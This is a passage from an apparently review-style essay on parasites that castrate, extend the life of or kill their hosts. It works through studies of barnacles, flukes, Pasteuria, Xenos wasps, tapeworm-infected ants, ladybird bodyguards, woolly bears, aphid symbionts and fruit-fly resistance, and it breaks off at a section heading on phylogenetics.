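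How *Sacculina* castrates the crab is only partly known. Martin and colleagues compared gene activity in the rootlets and the sac, and found that two genes more active in the rootlets belong to a family of crustacean hormones, some of which block moulting or the growth of the reproductive organs. These genes are good candidates for the cause of castration, but the samples came from a single parasite, and it is unclear whether the hormones leave the rootlets. In the red king crab, a related barnacle also invades the reproductive organs directly, along with glands and nerves that affect moulting and sexual development, according to *Symbionts of Red King Crab from the Sea of Okhotsk*.

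### Flukes that use a snail for years

Flukes are parasitic flatworms, and the young of many species castrate snails. At least 18 species castrate the California horn snail, which inhabits salt marshes and can live six to ten years. *Mortality affects adaptive allocation to growth and reproduction* (Hechinger 2010) describes how flukes infect and castrate this snail. Fluke eggs reach the marsh in bird droppings. A snail becomes infected when it swallows an egg or when a newly hatched larva swims into it. The fluke soon castrates the snail and multiplies inside it by cloning, and fluke tissue replaces the snail's reproductive tissue.

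The clones then release free-swimming offspring, often for years. These offspring form cysts in fish and invertebrates, and birds become infected by eating those animals. Infected snails appear to reach about the same maximum age as uninfected ones.

A permanently castrated snail leaves no more descendants however it uses its energy, so natural selection cannot favour snails that are better at dividing their energy after castration. It can, however, favour flukes that make them better at it. Hechinger therefore treats a castrated snail as the fluke's body and predicts the snail's growth from the fluke's prospects.

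Those prospects differ because when two species of fluke infect the same snail, the dominant one usually kills the other. A fluke that is likely to lose its snail soon has little to gain from making the snail larger, because it would produce more offspring in a larger snail only later. Hechinger marked about 20,000 snails with yellow paint, released them at 18 sites and measured the new shell on those recaptured months later. The main analysis covered 1,686 snails and eight species of fluke.

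Most of the fluke species made their snails grow faster than uninfected ones, and one made them grow up to three times as fast. As predicted, flukes that were more likely to be killed by a rival species caused less growth. Uninfected snails fitted the same pattern when Hechinger counted castration as their equivalent of death. The correlation was strong (−0.86), but it is based on only ten points, one for each fluke species and one for each sex of uninfected snail. Earlier studies of the same snail had found no extra growth, which Hechinger attributes partly to small samples.

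Snails infected with the same fluke species did not grow less at sites where dominant flukes were more common, so the flukes do not seem to respond to the local risk from dominant flukes. The differences in snail growth between fluke species more likely evolved over many generations in which some species kept their snails longer than others. This explanation applies the reasoning behind the killing-time models to host growth.

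### The energy that would have gone into eggs

How much a castrator gains depends on how much its host would have put into breeding. In *The bigger, the better?* (2017), Nagler, Hörnig and colleagues cite estimates that reproduction accounts for 12 to 25 percent of body mass in female decapods, the group that includes crabs and shrimps. They used X-ray scans to measure parasitic barnacles inside their hosts, and found that one had 17.8 percent of the volume of its hermit crab and another had 18.1 percent of the volume of its shrimp.

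These figures fit the idea that the parasite takes roughly the resources the host would have used to breed. The evidence is thin because Nagler and colleagues could measure the whole parasite in only one animal of each kind, and the comparison is between parasite volume and egg mass. In the horn snail, reproductive organs make up about 15 percent of the soft tissue in both sexes. Hechinger warns that such percentages show how much tissue is present at one time, not how fast energy passes through it. Two animals with equally large ovaries may lay eggs at very different rates.

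In *Starvation reveals the cause of infection-induced castration and gigantism*, Cressler, Nelson and colleagues (2014) used standard values for the weight and carbon content of water flea eggs and of spores of *Pasteuria*, a bacterium that infects water fleas. By those values, one egg contains as much carbon as about 288,000 spores. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.5 million spores for one clutch, which would then correspond to about 16 eggs.

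This figure compares only the material in eggs and spores, so preventing a clutch would not necessarily produce 4.5 million more spores. In Ben-Ami's data, each additional offspring goes with 10,000 to 18,000 fewer spores, which contain only about 3 to 6 percent of the carbon in an egg. The true reduction in spores per offspring may be larger, since a well-fed host can produce more of both eggs and spores, which would hide part of the trade-off. But some of the carbon that castration frees must also go to uses other than spores.

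### Starving water fleas to find out who benefits

Much of that carbon goes into the host's body, which grows unusually large. This growth might help the host outlive the infection and breed again, or it might help the bacterium produce more spores. Cressler and colleagues studied where the bacterium gets its energy to work out what castration and enlarged growth do for it.

They compared three models, in which the bacterium draws on the host's general reserves, on the energy assigned to growth, or on the energy assigned to reproduction. In all three, castration redirects energy from eggs to growth, but their predictions differ when a host has more energy to put into reproduction.

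| Source of the bacterium's energy | Size of infected host | Age at castration | Number of spores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reserves | Larger | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Energy for growth | Larger | Unchanged | Higher |
| Energy for reproduction | Larger | Earlier | Higher |
| Result of the experiment | Larger | Unchanged | Higher |

Cressler and colleagues varied this energy by giving all the animals the same total amount of food at different intervals, from one to six days. Longer gaps reduced reproduction much more than growth. Uninfected water fleas fed every four days were 7 percent smaller than those fed daily, but they reproduced 48 percent less. The researchers exposed 240 nine-day-old water fleas to spores, kept another 120 as controls and ended the experiment on day 42.

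Infected animals that were fed less often grew less and contained fewer spores, but they stopped breeding at the same age as the others. Only the second model predicts all three results. The bacterium apparently takes energy that the host would otherwise use for growth, and castration makes more of that energy available. About half of the carbon freed by castration went into spores and half into extra host tissue.

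Only 41 infected animals lived long enough to be analyzed, including three in the group fed every five days. Longer gaps between meals also killed more animals. The carbon missing from eggs closely matched the carbon found in spores and host tissue, which further supports the second model.

Castration therefore benefits the bacterium, but the benefit of the host's larger body is less certain. A large water flea can eat more where food is plentiful, which would eventually give the parasite more energy. The experiment could not test this because it fixed the food supply. The growth may be only a by-product of castration if all strains of *Pasteuria* divide the freed energy in the same way, but Cressler and colleagues mention a result that suggests they don't. After five generations of selection, strains chosen for killing late had fewer spores early in the infection than strains chosen for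 killing early, but more later. We would expect this if the late killers initially put more energy into the host's growth.

Before the parasite castrates them, infected water fleas often produce larger clutches than healthy ones of the same age. This early breeding may also slow the parasite by leaving less energy for growth. Water fleas that detect chemicals from fish shift energy from growth to eggs, and experiments have found that they carry fewer spores if infected.

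### Paper wasps that carry a male or a female parasite

A barnacle and a fluke differ in far more than how long they need a host, which weakens comparisons between parasite species. The insect *Xenos vesparum* allows a comparison within one species, between the sexes. It is a twisted-wing insect (order Strepsiptera) that castrates the European paper wasp, *Polistes dominula*. The female never leaves her host, while the male leaves in summer as a winged adult, mates and dies within hours.

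Both sexes of *Xenos* enter the wasp while it is a larva in the nest. After the wasp becomes an adult, part of the parasite pushes out between the plates of the wasp's abdomen. Infected female wasps do no work for the colony, desert it early in the season and gather on plants, where the parasites mate. The female *Xenos*, by then mostly eggs and fat, produces tiny larvae that move from the wasp onto flowers or nests and infect the next wasp larvae. She can do this in summer or, if her host survives the winter, in spring.

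Future queens normally survive the winter, but workers usually live for only 30 to 40 days. Beani, Dallai and colleagues (2021), in *A Strepsipteran parasite extends the lifespan of workers in a social wasp*, tested whether a female parasite could keep a worker alive through the winter. In early July 2018 they caught wasps on two flowering bushes near Florence and put them in a large cage with sugar, water, and natural light and temperature. The analysis included 34 workers with one female parasite, 30 with one male and 21 with none. In October the researchers added 25 uninfected future queens. The table gives the number alive at some of the monthly checks.

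| Check | Workers with a female parasite | Workers with a male parasite | Uninfected workers | Uninfected future queens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 33 | 30 | 20 | – |
| September | 22 | 18 | 14 | – |
| October | 22 | 15 | 6 | 25 |
| November | 22 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| January | 22 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| March | 22 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

About two-thirds of the workers carrying a female were still alive at the end of March, when the experiment ended. All those that lived to September survived the winter. Only 14 of the 25 future queens survived from October to March, but they had spent the summer outdoors, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

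The monthly counts show that half of the workers carrying a male were still alive in October and that the last died between the January and February checks, although the paper's abstract states that all of them died during the summer. They did not die significantly sooner than uninfected workers, so the experiment gives no sign that a male shortens its host's life by leaving. Workers carrying a female lived much longer than either group.

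A male's emergence may still harm its host. Of the 30 males, 23 emerged. The other seven were in workers that died between October and January, among the last of their group to die. Beani and colleagues suggest that the hole a male leaves behind lets in infections. Another possible explanation is that the males that failed to emerge had developed poorly and taken less from their hosts.

The male and female parasites differ in how they develop as well as in how long they stay. A male moults two more times than a female and builds a hard case in which to turn into an adult. This may use up more of the wasp's reserves, even though the female is about twice his size. Workers carrying a female had more fat than uninfected workers, but those carrying a male did not. Some of the difference in survival could come from the reserves used to produce a winged male. A stronger test would kill the female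 parasite in early autumn and record whether the worker still survived the winter.

The workers most likely survived because of their stored fat. Wasps live on stored fat while they hibernate, and workers that overwintered had more of it than those that carried a female but died in summer. But the researchers could measure fat only after death. A wasp that died in August had less time to store fat, so its low fat may be a result of dying early as well as a cause.

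Beani and colleagues also had to infer which wasps were workers. The two castes look alike in this species, so they relied on the date, because wasps that emerge before mid-July are normally workers. Some early females instead leave the nest, wait out the winter and found their own colony the next year. A few of these may have been in the cage, but they would have to be much more common among wasps carrying a female parasite to explain why 22 of 34 of those wasps survived, compared with one of 21 uninfected wasps. The worker groups also had heads of similar size, while the future queens were larger, which is further evidence against a mix-up.

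Nobody knew which colonies the wasps came from, so differences between families could have affected the result. All the wasps lived in one cage with plenty of food and no predators, and the survival rate in the wild may be lower. Beani and colleagues suggest that infected wasps benefit from avoiding dangerous work for the colony. This could help them survive in the wild, but it does not explain the result in the cage, where the uninfected workers had no colony to work for either.

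The extra months are clearly useful to the parasite, since 16 of the 22 female parasites whose hosts overwintered had larvae ready in spring. The infected workers' ovaries remained undeveloped, and the workers had also stopped helping to raise their relatives, which is the main way an uninfected worker would have contributed to the next generation. The experiment ended before any of the surviving workers could spread the parasite, so the benefit to *Xenos* is expected on good grounds but has not been observed.

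The parasites' long dependence on their hosts did not protect every host. Twelve of the 34 workers with a female parasite died by September, and eight of the parasites in those twelve had already produced larvae. The proportion was about the same for female parasites in the workers that survived, so producing offspring does not explain which hosts died.

### Ants that outlive their nest-mates

A tapeworm that lives in ants extends its host's life without castrating it. The ant, *Temnothorax nylanderi*, nests in hollow acorns and sticks on the forest floor in central Europe. Ant larvae become infected when workers feed them the tapeworm's eggs. One ant can carry up to 70 young tapeworms, which can mature only inside a woodpecker that breaks open the nest and eats the ants.

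Beros, Lenhart and colleagues (2021), in *Extreme lifespan extension in tapeworm-infected ant workers*, followed 57 colonies in the laboratory for three years. At the end, 52 of 98 infected workers were alive. All the marked uninfected workers in the same colonies had died, as had all but three of the 280 in colonies without the tapeworm. Infected workers survived an average of 842 days during the study, nearly as long as the queens (862 days). Young uninfected workers averaged 296 days and older ones 254.

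The real difference in lifespan is probably greater, because the infected ants were at least a year old at the start, whereas the young uninfected workers were ten days old. The study also missed any infected ants that died in their first year, before it began. However, the older uninfected workers started at a similar age as the infected ants, and they died soonest.

Infected workers do very little. They sit among the brood, are slow to flee and rarely beg for food, but other ants groom and feed them more than they do the queen. Their scent seems to attract the attention. When Beros and colleagues coated glass beads with chemicals from the ants' skin, workers more often touched the beads that smelled of infected nest-mates. The extra care may help infected ants live longer, but Beros and colleagues did not test this.

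The infection also appears to harm uninfected workers in the same colony. Older uninfected workers died at 1.44 times the rate of those in colonies without the tapeworm. The effect on young workers was smaller and of borderline statistical significance. Beros and colleagues suspect that looking after infected ants adds to the workload, although the uninfected workers showed no signs of strain in their metabolism or fat reserves. Queens in infected colonies lived as long as other queens, and earlier fieldwork found that infected colonies reproduced as successfully as others. The infected ants' longer lives may therefore shorten those of other workers, but they do little harm to the colony as a whole.

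The infected workers can still lay eggs, and if the queen is removed, their ovaries develop more than those of uninfected workers. While she is present, workers put few resources into reproduction, so castrating them would probably benefit the tapeworm little. The tapeworm needs the ant to survive until a woodpecker finds the nest and eats the ant, and a longer life gives more time for this to happen. If Beros and colleagues are right that the tapeworm extends the ant's life for this reason, it protects the ant from early death because that makes a bird more likely to eat the ant.

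### Whether a castrated host can breed again

When a crab loses the barnacle's sac, the barnacle's rootlets can survive inside the crab and grow a new sac. In *Sacculina polygenea*, this happens one to three times during the host's life, and the crab, which remains infected throughout, can moult and grow between sacs.

Some hosts outlive the parasite. *Sylon hippolytes*, a barnacle that infects shrimps, lives for a year at most. Nagler and colleagues describe how its sac releases a single brood and falls off, leaving a scar on the shrimp's abdomen. Castration by this parasite reportedly reverses after it dies. When *Sacculina* is removed from a shore crab, a female normally regrows ovarian tissue, while a male usually develops complete or partial ovaries instead of testes. Counts of the young that former hosts produce would be much better evidence of restored fertility than regrown tissue.

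Former hosts are also hard to recognize in the wild. Female hermit crabs carry their eggs on a limb that males normally lack or have only as a stub. Kajimoto and colleagues looked for this limb in males. In one species, 65 of 171 males with sacs of the barnacle *Peltogasterella gracilis* had it, but so did four of 65 males without a sac. Those four may once have carried a parasite, or they may have been newly infected and not yet developed a sac. Dissecting the crabs and testing them for the barnacle's DNA could show which explanation is right.

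Recovery seems to be rarer in snails. According to Hechinger, systems in which castrators often die and the host recovers are "seemingly rare", and long-lived hosts do not generally outlive the infection. Because flukes clone themselves inside the snail, the infection can continue after individual flukes die. Water fleas sometimes recover from *Pasteuria*, according to Cressler and colleagues, who expect this mainly in animals with few bacteria.

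A castrated host's best chance of breeding again thus comes when the parasite dies first. The parasite's continuing need for the host may keep the host alive long enough for this to happen, but it also keeps the host sterile. When that need ends, a shrimp with *Sylon* gets a chance to breed again, whereas a host-killer's victim can expect to die.

### A long life in the parasite's service

The wasps and ants are good evidence that a parasite's longer need for its host can be associated with a longer life for the host. The snails are weaker evidence, because the finding about their maximum age comes from unpublished analyses. Each parasite benefits from its host's survival. The wasps' parasite can produce larvae for another season, the snails' flukes can produce offspring for years, and the ants' parasite has a better chance of reaching a woodpecker. None of these studies is evidence that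 need alone would protect a host if the parasite gained nothing from the host living longer.

Which other functions a castrated host keeps depends on what the parasite can use. When a snail grows, the fluke inside it gains room and food, and infected snails often grow faster than healthy ones. A moulting crab would shed the shell around the stalk of the barnacle's sac, which may be why *Sacculina* benefits from preventing moults even though the crab stops growing. Castrated crabs still show parental behaviour because it is useful to the barnacle, and it appears even in males, which would never have cared for eggs.

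Loss of reproduction is the most consistent harm to hosts of parasitic castrators, as castration theory predicts. A parasite that needs its host for years has more to gain from the energy the host no longer uses to reproduce than one that leaves after a few weeks, so needing the host for longer can make the loss more complete.

A longer life may even harm other members of the host's species. A parasitized paper wasp worker that survives the winter without breeding or helping relatives has no higher evolutionary fitness than one that died in September. In spring, its parasite can release larvae that infect the next generation of wasps.

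## Rearing records and breeding experiments: hosts that resist, survive or recover

In *Diversity and evolution of bodyguard manipulation*, Maure, Daoust and colleagues (2013) report that parasitoids almost always kill their hosts, and cite two exceptions, one in a ladybird and one in a caterpillar. It is hard to tell how unusual such cases are, because much of what entomologists know about parasitoids in nature comes from rearing, which is better suited to finding parasitoids than to learning what happens to their hosts.

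### What rearing finds and misses

To rear parasitoids, researchers collect insects in the field, keep them in containers with food and wait to see what emerges. For *Interactions between the Multicolored Asian Lady Beetle Harmonia axyridis and the Parasitoid Dinocampus coccinellae* (2016), Dindo, Francati and colleagues collected 1,348 harlequin ladybirds around Bologna and kept them in boxes of up to 30. About 4 percent produced a wasp, always *Dinocampus coccinellae*. They counted a ladybird as successfully parasitized only if an adult wasp emerged, so the figure leaves out any ladybird that had destroyed the wasp's egg or had died with the larva still inside.

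An attack can end in four ways, which a rearing record does not always distinguish.

| Host | Parasitoid's young | What a rearing record usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | Survive | A parasitized host |
| Survives | Survive | A parasitized host, whose survival goes unnoticed unless someone keeps it |
| Dies | Die | An unexplained death |
| Survives | Die | A healthy host |

Researchers can find more parasitoids by dissecting hosts than by waiting for adult parasitoids to emerge. *Parasitoids of the Sawfly, Arge pullata, in the Shennongjia National Nature Reserve* reports that only seven adult wasps, from three species, emerged from sawfly cocoons, whereas dissection of sawfly larvae revealed 79 young wasps. The two counts come from different stages of the sawfly's life, so the difference between them does not measure how many wasps died.

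Dissection has the opposite weakness, because it kills the host and cannot show whether the host would have lived. Even when a parasitoid emerges, researchers may have no reason to keep the host. Moore and colleagues froze their hornworms 48 hours after the wasps began to come out, to count the larvae left inside. Other work has established that hornworms die within about two weeks. For a less familiar species, a record that a parasitoid emerged is weak evidence that the host died. To measure a death rate reliably, researchers need to follow hosts known to have a parasitoid until those hosts die or breed.

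### Ladybirds that recover after guarding a cocoon

*Dinocampus coccinellae* is unusual in attacking adult ladybirds. The female lays a single egg in the beetle, and the larva grows in the beetle's body cavity, badly damaging its reproductive organs and fat body. When ready to pupate, the larva forces its way out and spins a cocoon between the ladybird's legs. The ladybird stays on top, partly paralysed, and twitches when disturbed. Maure and colleagues report that the ladybird's presence protects the cocoon from predators, and they suspect that its warning colours help.

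The larva is no longer in contact with the ladybird's tissues at this point, so something it left behind must keep the beetle in place. The likely cause is an RNA virus described in *Who is the puppet master?*. Female wasps store the virus in the oviduct, and it multiplies in their larvae and passes from them to the ladybird. According to Barclay, Broad and colleagues (2024), in *The genome sequence of a braconid wasp, Dinocampus coccinellae*, the virus then multiplies in the beetle's nervous system and causes temporary paralysis.

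The evidence for the virus's role is a correlation between its replication and the ladybird's behaviour. Cosmos magazine's *Wasps turn ladybirds into zombies* reports that every individual tested carried the virus, and that the researchers planned to produce wasps without it. The case would be much stronger if ladybirds attacked by virus-free wasps walked away from the cocoon. The article also reports that some ladybirds clear the virus and resume their normal lives.

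Estimates of how many parasitized ladybirds recover vary widely. In an experiment that Fanny Maure and others published in 2011, about a quarter recovered despite standing guard for a week without food, according to Discover's *Wasps, ladybirds and the perils of hiring zombie bodyguards*. A later experiment, in *Host nutritional status mediates degree of parasitoid virulence*, compared parasitized spotted ladybirds on different diets. Of those that ate only pollen, 48 percent recovered, while 65 to 81 percent did on diets that included aphids. Field observations also suggested that a ladybird's fate depended on how much food was available.

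Wasps emerged from about half of the ladybirds that ate both aphids and pollen, the lowest rate on any diet, but these wasps were the largest. A well-fed ladybird may be better at stopping the larva, but also a richer source of food for any larva that survives.

In *Host behaviour manipulation as an evolutionary route towards attenuation of parasitoid virulence*, Maure, Doyon and colleagues (2014) found that some ladybirds can still reproduce after the wasp has left. Barclay and colleagues mention very large ladybirds that bred again and then served as hosts again. They observe that in such cases the parasitoid has essentially become a parasite.

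Maure and colleagues suggest that guarding made recovery possible. A wasp larva that kills the ladybird loses the protection of a living guard while it pupates, so selection favours larvae that leave the ladybird in fair condition. Some ladybirds may then be healthy enough to recover. The wasp's need for a guard would explain why the ladybird lives until the adult wasp emerges, but its later recovery would be a by-product, since the wasp no longer needs it.

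Guarding alone cannot explain why some ladybirds recover, because guarding hornworms invariably starve. A ladybird is already an adult when the wasp attacks, so it has no metamorphosis left to complete, whereas the hornworm still needs hormones and tissues that its parasitoid has disrupted. The ladybird's paralysis also wears off in some individuals, while the hornworm never regains its appetite. No experiment has separated these explanations, but they suggest that recovery depends at least as much on the kind of damage as on how long the parasitoid needed the host.

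### Woolly bears that survive flies

The best-documented caterpillar exception is a woolly bear, *Arctia virginalis*, from the coast of northern California. Its parasitoid, *Thelaira americana*, is a tachinid, part of a large family of flies whose larvae develop inside other insects. Karban, Pepi and colleagues (2026) report in *Precipitation Drives the Abundance and Distribution of Arctia virginalis* that the fly kills only about half of the caterpillars it develops in. The survivors grow more slowly and weigh less when they pupate, but become moths that can reproduce.

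Infection rates overstate deaths when some infected hosts survive. Karban and colleagues dissected a sample of caterpillars every year from 1985 to 2020, and in some years more than 70 percent contained fly larvae. If half of those would have survived, the fly killed about 35 percent of the caterpillars in such a year, half the toll we would get by assuming that a parasitoid always kills its host.

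Parasitized woolly bears also change which plants they prefer to eat, and the change makes them more likely to survive after the fly has left. The caterpillar can therefore still affect its own survival while it carries the larva.

*Does Anti-parasitoid Defense Influence Host-plant Selection by a Generalist Caterpillar?* reports that parasitoids are the main cause of death among older caterpillars of another woolly bear, *Grammia geneura*, but that some survive attack by the tachinid *Exorista mella* in the field. In the laboratory, the survival of parasitized caterpillars again depended on the plants they ate.

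*Self-Medication as Adaptive Plasticity* describes a follow-up experiment on plant toxins. Researchers placed two *Exorista* eggs on each of half the caterpillars and left the other half alone. Within each group, some caterpillars received an artificial food containing 0.1 percent of a plant toxin, a concentration in the middle of the natural range, and others received the same food without it. Comparing these groups can show whether the toxin helps parasitized caterpillars in particular or is good or bad for all of them. Parasitized caterpillars ate more of the toxins, which the researchers interpret as self-medication.

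A woolly bear's survival does not harm *Thelaira*, which has already left the caterpillar and can still become an adult. But when a caterpillar resists *Exorista*, it survives because the fly's larvae die.

### Deaths that produce no parasitoid

Hosts also die in attacks that leave the parasitoid without offspring. Falcon-Brindis, Stireman and colleagues (2022), in *Parasitism of Corn Earworm, Helicoverpa zea*, studied a caterpillar that eats hemp flower buds in Kentucky. In the field, 45 percent of the caterpillars had tachinid fly eggs on their skin. The researchers took 200 caterpillars with eggs and 76 without to the laboratory and reared each one separately on hemp. Of those with eggs, 45.9 percent died, compared with 19.1 percent of those without. Only 9 percent of those with eggs produced an adult fly.

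If caterpillars with eggs would otherwise have died at the same rate as those without, the flies caused about 27 extra deaths in every 100 caterpillars. At most nine of these deaths led to an adult fly, so about two-thirds would have brought the flies no offspring.

This estimate is rough. The caterpillars did not receive eggs at random, so those with eggs may have differed in other ways. The paper's mortality figures for seven collection dates also average about 67 percent, well above the 45.9 percent in the text. Elsewhere the paper describes the same range of figures as the share of caterpillars that produced fly pupae. If that description is right, many flies fed successfully and then died before becoming adults. Falcon-Brindis and colleagues suspect that compounds in hemp, or its poor nutritional value, harmed both the caterpillars and the flies.

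Most of the visible eggs belonged to *Winthemia rufopicta*, whose larvae take several days to hatch and burrow in. A caterpillar could carry up to 22 eggs, but no more than two flies emerged from any caterpillar, and usually only one did. Caterpillars with one to five eggs lived for a median of 19 days, compared with five days for those with more than ten eggs. Extra eggs raised the chance that at least one adult fly would emerge, but lowered each egg's chance of producing an adult. Caterpillars died soonest when the most larvae were competing for them, although all the larvae depended equally on their host.

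The wound or venom from a parasitoid's sting can also kill a host, even if the female lays no egg or the egg fails. Females of some wasp species kill hosts by feeding on them, usually by drinking fluid from the wound. The protein helps them produce more eggs, so the wasp benefits even though the dead host yields no offspring.

Failed parasitoid development is another cause. Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance in response to an invasive host*, explain that native wasps sometimes lay eggs in newly arrived species in which their young cannot survive. The host may still die, as happens when some native wasps attack the eggs of the brown marmorated stink bug, an invasive farm pest, and when others attack larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila suzukii*. A similar case is the heat-struck hornworms that never pupated, although their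 wasps had died as eggs.

Most models of hosts and parasitoids leave out attacks that kill both. They assume that either the host dies and the parasitoid emerges, or the parasitoid dies and the host lives. Kruitwagen and colleagues simulated wasps with access to a suitable host and an unsuitable newcomer. In some cases, the wasps were less likely to evolve the ability to develop in the newcomer when failed attacks killed it than when it survived them.

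A parasitoid that kills its host without producing offspring can still be useful to people, because a grower benefits about as much from a dead caterpillar whether or not a wasp emerges from it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding and Trait Improvement of Insect Natural Enemies*, include this kind of killing among the traits that researchers have selected for or evaluated in insects used against pests.

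These deaths weaken any simple link between a host's usefulness and its fate. Female wasps attack stink bug eggs in which their offspring cannot develop, mistaking the eggs for usable hosts. The eggs would be safer if the wasps recognized them as unsuitable.

### Walling in the egg

A host's best chance to save itself often comes soon after the attack, while the parasitoid is still an egg. If a fruit-fly larva's blood cells seal the egg in a capsule in time, the wasp dies and the fly can grow up with the black remains inside its body.

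Breeding experiments can show whether flies differ genetically in their ability to resist parasitoid wasps and what disadvantages resistance brings. Researchers expose larvae to wasps, breed from the survivors and repeat this for several generations, while keeping unselected lines for comparison. In *Trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1997) used this method to breed flies that were better at resisting the wasp *Asobara tabida*, but the resistant larvae competed less well with other larvae when food was short.

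Fellowes, Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1998), in *Trade-off associated with selection for increased ability to resist parasitoid attack*, found the same cost when they selected for resistance to a different wasp, *Leptopilina boulardi*. In *Association between feeding rate and parasitoid resistance in Drosophila melanogaster* (1999), they showed that larvae from both sets of resistant lines fed more slowly than larvae from unselected lines. Because two separate rounds of selection led to the same side effect, chance is unlikely to have produced it.

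*Basis of the trade-off between parasitoid resistance and larval competitive ability* offers a possible reason why resistant larvae feed slowly. Resistant larvae had about twice as many blood cells per unit volume of blood, and the researchers propose that they put limited resources into defence that would otherwise have supported feeding. The experiments establish that resistance and slow feeding evolve together, but the shared-resource explanation is still a hypothesis.

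A simple calculation shows when resistance is worth this cost. Let p be the chance that a wasp attacks a larva. Let s₀ be the chance that an ordinary larva survives an attack and s₁ the chance for a resistant one. If resistance reduces survival by a fraction c through poorer feeding, resistant flies do better overall when

c < p(s₁ − s₀)/(1 − p + ps₁)

Suppose resistance raises survival after an attack from 10 to 50 percent. If wasps attack one larva in five, resistance is worth having as long as it lowers survival in other ways by less than about 9 percent. If they attack one in fifty, that reduction must be less than 1 percent. The reduction may be close to zero when food is plentiful, so the balance can shift from place to place and year to year. This may be why fruit flies still vary in resistance even though selection can readily raise it.

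When a fly's blood cells form a capsule around a wasp egg, the fly survives because the wasp dies. The capsule doesn't make the wasp less harmful, because the wasp cannot switch to a milder way of using its host.

### Aphids that survive but have few young

Surviving an attack does not always preserve the host's ability to breed. Some aphids carry *Regiella insecticola*, a bacterium that protects them from parasitoid wasps. In *Endosymbiotic Regiella insecticola reduce mummification in native and transinfected aphid hosts*, Gill, Thia and colleagues (2026) tested how much protection it gives three aphid species that are crop pests. One species carried *Regiella* naturally, and the researchers had introduced it into the other two. Within each species, they compared infected and uninfected aphids that were genetically the same.

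The researchers put one female wasp in a cup with about 11 young aphids for 48 hours. A successful wasp larva eats the aphid from inside and pupates in its dried shell, called a mummy. By the usual measure, the bacterium *Regiella* protected aphids in all three species. Aphids with *Regiella* were much less likely to become mummies, and fewer of those that died produced an adult wasp.

In two of the species, Gill and colleagues then left the surviving aphids to breed and counted the populations two or three weeks after they finished recording mummies. Groups with *Regiella* were on the whole no larger than groups without it, even though more of their founders had survived.

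To find out why, the researchers watched wasps attack green peach aphids and moved each aphid to its own dish after it was stung. Every stung aphid without *Regiella* died or became a mummy, and none had young. Stung aphids with *Regiella* often survived, but 57 percent of the survivors had no young, and the group as a whole had very few. Tests for wasp DNA in the aphids closely matched the stings the researchers had seen.

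Most of the new aphids in both kinds of group were therefore probably born to aphids the wasp had missed. Gill and colleagues suggest that the sting, venom or cells released from the wasp's egg damage the aphid's developing ovaries. The stung aphids were only three days old, and older ones might lose less of their fertility. Unstung aphids that had shared a dish with a wasp also tended to have fewer young than those never exposed, so stress may account for a small part of the effect.

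The bacterium may still benefit the aphids over a longer period. Few wasps emerged from the protected aphids to attack the next generation. Since aphids often live among genetically identical relatives, an aphid that prevents a wasp from developing could protect copies of its own genes even if it has no young itself. Gill and colleagues followed the insects through only one round of attack, which was not long enough to test this.

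Ladybirds show a similar loss when *Dinocampus* fails. Dindo and colleagues exposed 20 female harlequin ladybirds individually to a wasp for half an hour, and only three later produced a wasp cocoon. The other 17 would have counted as healthy in a rearing record, but they laid fewer eggs than unexposed females, and a smaller share of their eggs hatched. Some of the 17 may never have received a wasp egg. If so, those that did must have lost more than the group average.

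### Time to resist, and who else can use it

A host would have leverage if the parasitoid's need for it secured better treatment. Natural selection could have a similar effect to bargaining if larvae that did more damage left fewer offspring. The ladybird parasitized by *Dinocampus* comes closest to this. A larva that took too much would lose the beetle that guards it, so its need for the beetle probably does limit the harm. This limit lasts only until the adult wasp has left its cocoon, and it protects the beetle's life rather than its fertility.

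A host cannot get better treatment from a parasitoid by making itself less useful. If a caterpillar died early, the wasp larvae inside it would die too, but the caterpillar would be no better off. Its relatives might benefit if fewer wasps survived to attack them. That would favor the genes they share with the caterpillar, but it would not improve how the parasitoid treats its host.

The parasitoid's dependence more often gives the host time. A fruit fly can wall in a parasitoid's egg until it hatches. A hemp caterpillar may shed a parasitoid fly's eggs when it moults. Falcon-Brindis and colleagues suggest that a large caterpillar may also complete its development before the larvae can kill it, and larger caterpillars did survive more often. Hosts have this time when the parasitoid leaves them active, and much less when it paralyses them at once. A beetle larva that *Spathius agrili* has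 stung under the bark, for example, can neither moult nor move away.

The parasitoid's young can use the same time to disable these defences. A larva that must spend two weeks inside a living caterpillar benefits more from suppressing its host's immune system than a larva that feeds on a paralysed host from outside. Its need for the host therefore favours both keeping the host alive and weakening the host's defences.

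## Evolutionary trees and genomes: whether host-killers become less dependent

Parasitoid wasps have lived on other insects for more than 200 million years, during which some lineages could have lost their need for hosts while others came to need them more. Fossils record little of this. *Parasitoid biology preserved in mineralized fossils* identified 55 cases of parasitism among 1,510 fossil fly pupae from France, but describes such direct evidence as extremely rare. A wasp preserved inside a pupa shows what that species did, but not what its ancestors or descendants did. Biologists therefore rely mostly on the family trees of living species to find the order in which habits evolved.

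### Working out which habit came first

Biologists build an evolutionary tree by comparing the same stretches of DNA in many species. Each fork represents a common ancestor, and fossils of known age help date the forks. Researchers then record how each living species feeds and calculate which history of changes would most probably have led to that pattern.

Suppose two related groups are both parasitoids and their common ancestor descended from plant-eaters. Parasitoid life could have evolved once, before the groups separated, or twice, afterwards. Assume a habit has a 10 percent chance of changing along each branch of the tree. A single origin requires a change on the ancestral branch and none on the two later branches, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Two origins require no change on the ancestral branch and a change on both later ones, which has a probability of 0.9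 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. A single origin is therefore nine times as likely.

If the chance of change is 40 percent, the two probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096, so a single origin is only 1.5 times as likely. Trees are therefore much better evidence about habits that rarely change than about habits that change often. Published analyses use the same kind of calculation over hundreds of branches, but they estimate the rate of change from the data and allow for more change on longer branches.

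### One origin in wasps, several in flies and beetles

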